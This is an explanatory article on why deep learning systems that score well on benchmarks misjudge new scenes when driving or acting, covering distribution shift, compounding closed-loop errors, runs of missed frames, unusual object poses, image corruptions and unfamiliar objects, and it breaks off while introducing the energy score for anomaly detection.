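# Why deep learning systems with high benchmark accuracy misjudge new scenes in real-time interactive settings

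## What a benchmark score measures and what changes when a system acts

Deep learning is a way of building software by fitting a large neural network to examples rather than writing rules by hand. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, steer cars, move robot arms and play video games. Engineers mostly compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with known answers. A network can score near the top of a benchmark and still misjudge a new scene while driving or reaching for something. This happens for several separate reasons, which have different remedies, and understanding most of them requires knowing what the score measured.

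### Accuracy is an average

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarking as a simple method. Developers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything at all with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. They fit the network to the training examples and keep the test examples back. Accuracy is the share of test examples the network gets right. On MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers now consider the benchmark too easy and essentially solved.

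Nobody cares about those particular digits, of course. The score is interesting as an estimate of how the network will do on the next digit. Write $X$ for an input (an image, say), $Y$ for the right answer, and $P(X,Y)$ for the distribution, meaning how often each pairing of input and answer turns up. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 when the network $f$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then there are two error rates:

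$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad \hat L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average error over $n$ test cases, so accuracy is $1-\hat L$, and $L$ is the expected error on new cases. Developers want to know $L$ but can only observe $\hat L$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) builds its account of learning on this distinction.

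What connects the two is an assumption: each test case is an independent draw from the same $P$ that will produce the future cases. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two error rates can be:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L-L|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the measured accuracy has at least a 95% probability of lying within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. As *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses, this bound holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set, provided that nobody tuned the model on the test cases. Benchmarks can therefore give this guarantee without anyone having to understand the network, which largely explains why the field relies on them so heavily.

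But the guarantee covers only $P$. If the test cases come from one distribution and the scenes the car encounters come from another, a hundred times as many test cases will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The theory includes no check that the two distributions match. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that populations can change over time and then, "as is common in learning theory", largely sets the issue aside.

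An average also weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. Suppose overturned lorries make up one test image in 10,000. A network that gets all of them wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which would be too small to notice on most leaderboards.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use: $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$. It comes in several kinds because a joint distribution factors in two ways:

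$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Here $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is how likely each answer is, given the input. The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes three kinds of shift by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays put. Take a pedestrian detector that its developers trained on dry summer streets and then use in snow. The pictures are different, but a picture that shows a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. The textbook has a cautionary tale of this sort about a company that wanted a roadside detector and trained it partly on images from a game engine. It worked very well on test images from the same engine and was a disaster in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned the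 texture. (It's an anecdote, without numbers. Still, it shows how a test set can share the flaw of the training set and so hide it.)

In label shift, the mix of answers $P(Y)$ changes, but the appearance of each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, a detector might be trained in a suburb where 1% of roadside shapes are cyclists, then used in a city centre where 20% are. Suppose it detects a blurred shape at dusk, and cyclists are ten times as likely as other roadside shapes to look like that. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shape is a cyclist is about 9% in the suburb and about 71% in the city. A network that fits the suburban data perfectly will still output 9% in the city, and a planner that acts only on probabilities above one half will continue as if the road were clear.

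Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the rule that connects inputs to answers, while the inputs stay the same. For example, drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, but drivers in New York City may not unless a sign permits it. A red light at an empty crossing looks the same in both places, so better vision would not help a system tell which rule applies.

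Real shifts rarely fit just one of these categories. Snow changes how a street looks and also keeps cyclists at home, so $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ change together. The formal definitions also overlap, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds a stipulation to separate covariate shift from label shift. In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) argues that these categories only describe a symptom, and that developers should look at how people created and collected the data. He has a point, since model accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on new test sets for the photo collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, even though the makers of the new sets had closely followed the original procedure.

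The categories help developers choose a repair. Under covariate shift, developers can give each training example the weight $P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This works only if the training data contained such examples. Where $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. Such an input, unlike those in the training data, is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Concept shift requires new labels instead, because the old ones have become wrong.

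### Acting changes the distribution

The models discussed so far only label things. Calling a photograph a cat or a dog doesn't change which photograph comes next, but a self-driving car's actions affect what it sees next.

A policy is a model that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The state $s_t$ is the full situation at time $t$, which for a self-driving car includes its position, its speed and what everyone around it is doing. The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that reaches the sensors. The policy uses $o_t$ to choose an action $a_t$, and the next state follows the distribution $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Because this distribution depends on $a_t$, the policy's actions affect what it observes later.

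In an open-loop test, a driving policy receives recorded frames from a human's drive and outputs a path for each. A program measures how far each path lies from the one the human took. The next frame also comes from the recording, so the policy's output doesn't affect it. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the car carries out the policy's action, and the next frame shows the resulting scene.

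Suppose a driving policy holds a heading one degree off for one second at 15 m/s. In the open-loop test, this counts as a small discrepancy, and the next frame again shows the lane from the middle, where the human was. In the closed-loop test, the car is now 26 cm to one side, and the policy has to steer from a view that may be scarce in recordings of good driving. If it steers slightly worse from there, the errors compound because the next view will be even more unusual.

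Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the notation for this. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at time $t$ if policy $\pi$ has been in control since the start, and let

$$d_\pi=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_\pi^t$$

be its average over a run of $T$ steps. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert, here the human driver. An open-loop test on the expert's recordings estimates $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, the policy's error in the states that the expert visits. On the road what counts is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, its error in the states that it visits itself. The formulas differ by one subscript. Yet nobody can calculate $d_\pi$, because the dynamics of traffic are unknown and complex. The only way to sample it, as Ross and colleagues point out, is to let $\pi$ drive.

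A test set recorded from human drivers therefore does not sample $d_\pi$. A recording of the policy's own drives does, but only for that version of the policy, because a retrained network will visit other states. In the terms above, the difference between the states in the human recordings and those the policy visits is a covariate shift, since the right action in any given state stays the same. The policy produces this shift by driving, so it can occur even when the city, the season and the traffic are exactly as they were in the training data.

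Other road users also react to what a car does. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of these reactions in open-loop tests among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Another reason it lists is that open-loop scores often penalize good decisions. If the human driver overtook a parked van and the policy would have waited behind it, the distance between the two paths counts as error, even though waiting may have been safe. An open-loop score, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy drives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accordingly treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, useful because they take few resources to compute and are reproducible.

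Most closed-loop tests run in simulators, and a good score there doesn't prove that the simulator resembles the road. What happens in these tests also depends on the policy being tested. For example, a script might have another car cut in after five seconds. If the tested policy drives slowly, the other car cuts into an empty lane far ahead, and the policy passes without having to respond. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift. The paper uses a program that keeps adjusting the other cars so that the intended encounter still happens, and it scores whether the encounter occurred separately from how the policy handled it.

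### Six missed frames

Time matters even apart from the policy's influence. A detector that processes 10 frames a second and is right on 99% of them makes errors on 6 of the 600 frames it processes in a minute. Suppose that all six errors are failures to detect an obstacle ahead, and that the car is travelling at 15 m/s.

The accuracy is 99% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second, and the car travels 1.5 m before detecting the obstacle again. If they are consecutive, the car travels 9 m without detecting it.

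Neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so misses tend to come in runs. Whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as a low sun or an odd angle, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. The "independent" in i.i.d. therefore fails within a single minute of driving. If each frame did have an independent 1% chance of a miss, six particular frames in a row would all fail with probability $0.01^6$, or one in a trillion, which is roughly one such run in three thousand years of continuous driving. Accuracy does not measure how far real driving departs from independence.

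Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) face the same gap. *The missing link* (2021) treats the hazard as a property of sequences of errors, but the perception component works on single frames, so the argument needs an extra step to connect the two. In one of its examples, a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle. Together, the errors produce a wrong estimate of the vehicle's speed, and the car turns left in front of it.

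A tracker, the component that links detections over time, can bridge short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. Such a tracker would keep the obstacle through the run of six misses if it was already tracking it. Fourteen consecutive misses would lead to a crash, although fourteen misses in 1,400 frames is also 99% accuracy.

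Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect in simulation. They removed perception from the open-source driving software Apollo and gave its planner the true positions of objects with artificial errors added. In one set of runs, the car came up behind another vehicle, which averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and followed it to a red light. A random process switched the vehicle between detected and undetected, which let the researchers vary the share of detected frames and the length of the gaps in detection separately. Collisions fell as the share of detected frames rose to about 75%, but the success rate stayed flat above that. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when the share of detected frames was low.

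Scattered errors can also do harm. In another scene from the same experiments, a pedestrian walks across the road. The software detects the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes fails to link a detection to the previous one and treats the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this failure approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path and did not brake. The experiments used hand-made errors in one simulator with one planner, so the 75% figure is not a general threshold, but they are strong evidence that the effect of errors depends on their timing and on the scene.

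### Separate causes of misjudgement

"The model misjudged the scene" can thus mean at least five things:

- The input differs from the training data in viewpoint, setting or weather, though it shows a familiar kind of object.
- The object belongs to none of the categories in the training data, so every specific label the network can output is wrong.
- The network relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not what the task is about, like the texture of those rendered roadsides.
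- The policy's own small errors have carried the system into states that the expert never visited.
- The scene has changed while the network was still computing, so that a correct answer arrives too late.

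## Familiar objects in unfamiliar views, settings and image conditions

A network can misjudge a scene even if its training data covered every kind of object in it. The training photographs may show school buses only upright, in daylight and from the front, while the bus in the new scene lies on its side in the rain. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of covariate shift on still images, where they can change one property of an image at a time.

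### Remaking ImageNet by the original recipe

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the standard test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced the new test set mentioned earlier, on which accuracy fell. They collected candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, with a similar range of upload dates. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the category in question. They ran more than 60 models on the finished set of 10,000 images.

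All the networks did worse. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When the right answer could be any of a network's top five guesses, the best network's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

The drop has three possible sources. In the notation used earlier, with subscripts for the old and new tests:

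$$\hat L_{\text{new}}-\hat L_{\text{old}}=(\hat L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{new}})+(L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}})+(L_{\text{old}}-\hat L_{\text{old}})$$

The term $\hat L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{new}}$ is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is far too small to explain the drop. The term $L_{\text{old}}-\hat L_{\text{old}}$, which would be large if years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores, is a less likely explanation because the latest models, which came after the most tuning, tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This argument does not rule out a tuning effect of the same size for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. That leaves $L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}$, a difference between the two distributions, as the leading explanation.

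To find out what differed, the researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using the share of workers who had selected each picture. The set described so far matched the original ImageNet pictures in these shares, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test set. With pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and with the most popular pictures in each category, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet the choice between them changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks (then the usual design for image recognition) newer than AlexNet.

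So pictures that fewer people select are harder for networks. The reason is unclear, but small objects, photo filters and odd poses may contribute. Selection rates can't fully explain the networks' errors, because workers selected the matched pictures slightly more often than the original ones (73% against 71%) and the networks still did much worse on them. People seem to cope better. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, changing the test set made no significant difference to human accuracy.

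### Turning the objects around

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) varied only the object's position and orientation. They bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models, kept the best 30 (20 vehicles and ten other street objects, such as traffic lights), and rendered each against plain grey. To check that the rendering itself wasn't the problem, they first tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on ordinary views. It got 83% of them right, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs.

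With the 30 objects at random positions and angles, the network correctly labelled only 3.09% of the views of the median object. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference. Tilting an object about eight degrees from a view that the network had labelled correctly could be enough to make it fail. The wrong answers varied widely, and together the objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

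The 97% failure rate doesn't measure how often errors would occur on a real street, because random sampling gives an upside-down fire engine as much weight as an upright one and includes views in which the object is far from the camera and looks small. The correct answers were mostly for objects at close range. Still, lorries do overturn, and a self-driving car that comes up to one has to respond to it.

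Other networks failed on many of the same views. For each object, the researchers took 1,350 views that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and tested other networks on them. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different photo collection, failed on 75.5%. A likely reason is that all these networks learned from pictures that people chose to take, and people seldom photograph a fire engine from below. This is a concern for engineers who hope a backup network will catch the main network's mistakes, because a backup whose training data has the same gaps will tend to fail on the same views.

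Adding strange poses to the training data helped mostly with the objects shown in those poses. AlexNet's error on these 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same categories was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what the 30 objects look like from all sides, but very little about how a bus's appearance changes when it rolls over. This is perhaps unsurprising with so few examples per category.

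The setting of a familiar object, including what else is in view, can also change a detector's output for it. For ObjectNet, a photographic test set from 2019, Barbu and colleagues controlled the rotation, background and viewpoint of the objects, which photographers usually choose for themselves. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an object into a living-room scene, and the detector's output for other things in the room changed.

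In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects, each rotated around one axis at a time. Accuracy dropped by 29.5 points on average, ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. All the networks did worst at a quarter turn. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. A smaller network with the same training data and method did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images, so the extra data helped only a network large enough to use it.

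They also tested the networks on real footage that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on the remade ImageNet, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly equally well on both. People don't usually film a chair from underneath, so this test is milder than the rendered one and probably closer to what a household robot usually sees.

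### When the old score predicts the new one

Set against these failures is a more encouraging regularity. In the ImageNet experiment, a model's accuracy on the old test predicted its accuracy on the new one very closely:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}\approx 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2\%$$

Researchers later named this pattern "accuracy on the line". If it always held, developers could keep improving accuracy on the original benchmark and expect accuracy in new settings to rise too, though from a lower level.

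Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed over the test set with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The network classifies an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the same as adding standard normal noise to the difficulty and counting the network as right whenever the sum is below its skill. The sum has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the network's accuracy over the whole test set is

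$$\alpha_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides leaves an expression that is linear in $s_j$. Two test sets give two such expressions in the same $s_j$, and eliminating $s_j$ gives a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}})+v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}$$

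A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which makes $v$ negative and lowers every network's score without changing the ranking. The real scores roughly fit this pattern. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the best network fell from 0.95 to 0.59 and AlexNet fell from 0.16 to −0.15. Both drops are about a third of a unit, although AlexNet lost more percentage points.

The derivation gives each network a single skill for both tests, which suggests that networks would stop falling on the line if the tests required separate skills. Suppose one network's training data included overturned buses and another's did not. Each network would then need one skill for upright buses and another for overturned buses, and its score on the first would no longer determine its score on the second. The results of Abbas and Deny look like an example. SWAG, the network with the best ImageNet score in their collection, had learned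 from 3.6 billion images, yet Noisy Student did better on unusual poses with a twelfth as many. One difference is that Noisy Student's developers had rotated and sheared its training images (a form of data augmentation), whereas SWAG's had only cropped and flipped theirs.

### People need time for strange poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test. They rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual poses and asked for a choice between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds. In both groups, a flickering pattern followed each picture, meant to interrupt further processing of the image. Participants also took the test without a time limit, spending about two seconds on each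 picture.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The last five rows are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. SigLIP and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the same on upright objects but differed by more than 12 points on rotated ones, so accuracy on the easy test was again a poor predictor of accuracy on the hard one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

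The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because about half of the unusual poses were included for having fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the other half, the image-only networks did better, averaging 80.0%, but still fell far short of the nearly perfect human score.

The effect of viewing time is the most interesting result for systems that have to act. With 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as the image-only networks, but with more time they recovered completely. These networks are feed-forward, meaning that an image passes once through a fixed sequence of layers, so they do the same amount of computation on easy and hard images and gain nothing from a longer look. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to accumulate evidence, or to send signals back and forth between brain areas. Hurried people still make different mistakes from the networks.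 The networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people took in the overall structure and got it right even at 40 milliseconds.

A car moving at 15 m/s travels a little over 2 m in 150 milliseconds. Human drivers can usually look for longer than that, so in most driving a fairer human benchmark is closer to the top row of the table than to the third row.

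### Distortions that are rare on the web

People are no longer far ahead of networks at handling blur, noise and similar image conditions. The standard test was ImageNet-C, which adds such corruptions to ImageNet photographs. It was a reasonable test of unfamiliar conditions while networks learned from clean pictures. Newer networks learn from huge web collections such as LAION, which contain many blurred, grainy and badly compressed images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for these models. A good score on it could mean that a model handles new conditions well or that it has seen these ones before.

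One benchmark uses six image distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of smaller images, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the image sideways like a digital glitch, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. By a common measure of the distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

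The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and completed a total of 11,400 trials. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and clearly beat them on the other three distortions. People still outperformed every model on the strongest setting of the vertical lines. Only a few years earlier, people had been much better than networks on distorted images in general.

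The LAION-C results are good evidence that the best models can handle conditions they have never encountered, but the comparison with people slightly favors the models. It compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people on each distortion, and the highest of 58 scores benefits more from luck and selection. The original images also come from ImageNet, so the objects appear in their usual poses and settings. A model could do very well on LAION-C and still fail to recognize an overturned fire engine.

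A further experiment shows how much training on distorted images can improve accuracy. One large network classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. Li and colleagues then trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy rose to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers. The distorted pictures had contained usable information, but the network could not use it until it was trained on similar examples.

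The models also reach their scores differently from people. To measure this, Li and colleagues used error consistency, which asks whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance, so raw agreement of 82% gives $\kappa=0$. Between people and models, $\kappa$ ranged from 0 to about 0.4, about the same range as for older, weaker models. Li and colleagues think the best models combine many cues, probably including the background. Combining cues works well in this test, but a background cue can also be a shortcut.

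### Two tests from 2026

Vision-language models are increasingly the basis for robot and driving policies, so their weaknesses may carry over. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on common categories in everyday photographs and street scenes. They asked each model whether an image contained an object, such as a bicycle, and in a paired question whether it did not, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. GPT-4o answered 91.95% of questions correctly on ordinary combinations of image and category, but 65.13% on the hard set. Most models lost 20 to 30 points. Some models mainly missed objects. When the correct answer was yes, InternVL2.5-8B gave it 93% of the time on ordinary data but only 57% of the time on the hard set.

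Lin and colleagues' selection method limits what the hard set can show. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each category fits each image, and put a pair in the hard set if both models scored it as a poor fit. They count an object as OOD if it has an unusual form or is merely incidental to the scene. A bicycle at the edge of a street photograph could therefore qualify, although training data surely contains many similar images. Since the pairs were selected because two models handled them badly, other models' errors on them are only weak evidence that they are unfamiliar, though Lin and colleagues do report statistical tests in which the overlap with training data was negligible. In driving, missing a cyclist is dangerous even if the image is familiar.

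They also tried asking the models to reason step by step, which is the closest thing here to giving a person more time. Gemini improved from 63.54% to 73.45% on the hard set. But GPT-4o got worse, and even on ordinary data it fell from 91.95% to 78.13%. More computation does not reliably do for these models what a longer look does for people. (The models in this test are also older than the test itself.)

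Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 133 image corruptions in *VLM-RobustBench*. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% with clean images. Severe darkening lowered their scores by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it were behind slightly frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling (resizing an image and filling in the pixels) and from stretching the image out of shape.

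How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. Most mild corruptions were harmless, so an average over all of them would hide the few that do harm. This matters to anyone building a robot, because the robot's software may well resize camera images before the model receives them. Larger models were not reliably safer. The worst loss was 26.3 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 29.4 points for one with 30 billion.

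Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how the models cut an image into small patches. Darkening keeps the structure inside each patch, while glass blur scrambles it. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Part of the flip result may also be an artefact, because the researchers flipped the images without changing the questions or answers. Turning a picture over changes the right answer to a question about what is at the top.

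### Generalisation or wider exposure

Accuracy under unfamiliar conditions has clearly improved. This could be because models now generalise better, or because their training data covers more of the conditions they encounter. Developers want to know which, since exposure helps only with conditions included in the training data.

Some of the gain on distorted images looks like real generalisation. Before any extra training, the large network in the LAION-C experiment correctly classified 88.2% of the checkerboard pictures and 69.8% of the glitched ones, although its training data probably contained nothing quite like them. The two explanations also overlap, because training on many kinds of distortion may enable a network to handle a new kind.

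The evidence for generalisation is weaker when the object itself turns. In an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, training on strange poses did little to improve recognition of other objects in the same category. Noisy Student, which was trained on rotated images, was very robust to rotation of the whole flat picture but less robust to objects turned in depth, which image rotation cannot imitate. Gemini's results are the strongest evidence for generalisation, but nobody outside Google can check how many rotated objects were in its training data, so its near-human score could reflect either generalisation or training on similar views.

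Developers cannot expose a network to every condition that matters, because conditions also combine. When Abbas and Deny both rotated and resized objects, every network's accuracy fell further than under either change alone, and for most networks it was close to the product of the accuracies under each change. By that rule, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones would be right on about 64% of objects with both changes. A fleet of cars can record many foggy mornings and a fair number of overturned lorries, but very few overturned lorries in fog, where accuracy may be lower than in either condition alone.

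## Objects and events outside the trained categories

A network trained on lorries can label an overturned lorry correctly, although it often fails to. Most driving networks can't correctly label a sofa lying in the middle lane, because they have no class for it. Many of them learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose 19 classes include road, car and person but not sofa.

How a network handles the sofa depends on the type of network. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has to give the sofa's pixels one of the 19 labels, perhaps "car" or "road". An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises and treats the rest as background, so it may either mislabel the sofa or leave it out. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) counts both outcomes as blind spots of current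 perception software. Leaving the object out is dangerous because the planner then treats the space as free. A wrong label can also do harm, because planners use labels to predict how things will move. Before an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software had kept changing its label for her as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a confident label

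One might hope that the network would at least be unsure about the sofa. Often it isn't, and the reason lies in how classifiers compute confidence. The last layer produces a score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing over for "none of these".

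Suppose a network has only three classes, and the sofa scores 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the network outputs "car" with a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 93.6%. Now suppose a real car scores 12, 9 and 8. Each score is 8 higher than the sofa's, and scores should be higher for a familiar object, but the probability of "car" is still 93.6% because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Since only the differences between the scores matter, the sofa gets a high probability of "car" despite looking very little like one, because it looks even less like a pedestrian or a cyclist.

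Stronger features can make this worse. The scores are usually weighted sums of features the network computes from the image. If the sofa's features were all twice as strong, its scores would be roughly 8, 2 and 0, and the probability of "car" would rise to 99.7%.

Softmax confidence estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each answer given the input, assuming that one of the listed answers is right. Familiarity depends on $P(X)$, how often such inputs occur, which ordinary training does not require the network to estimate. Confidence can also be low for a familiar input. A distant shape that could be a car or a van gets low confidence, although the training data may contain thousands of shapes like it.

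Vision-language models have the same problem despite their larger vocabulary. A model such as CLIP compares an image with written descriptions supplied by an engineer, often applying softmax to the similarities, so it still has to choose from that list. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, point out that such models can report high similarity for a wrong label. They detected these errors better by also checking whether an image resembled other images of the predicted class. Their experiments concern misclassified images of known classes, though, which is an easier problem than the sofa.

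### Scoring unfamiliarity

Engineers therefore compute a separate score for how unfamiliar something is. In road scenes, they usually score each pixel and flag those above a threshold, a task known as anomaly segmentation. A lower threshold detects more unknown objects but also flags more ordinary road. Two measures summarise this trade-off.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better. To compute it, researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags.

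Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, and recall $R$ is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. As the threshold falls in steps $n=1,2,\dots$, recall rises, and

$$\text{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

A perfect detector has an average precision (AP) of 100%. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the data, which is often below 1%.

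The simplest detection method, maximum softmax probability, scores unfamiliarity as $1-\max_k p_k$, one minus the classifier's confidence. It needs no retraining, and it works when an unknown object produces nearly tied scores. But it gives the sofa and the real car in the example the same value, 0.064. On RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs of unexpected things on roads, such as animals, rocks and debris, Yan and Elger list an FPR95 of 68.4% for this method. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flags about two thirds of the normal ones, which makes it useless for driving.

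The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

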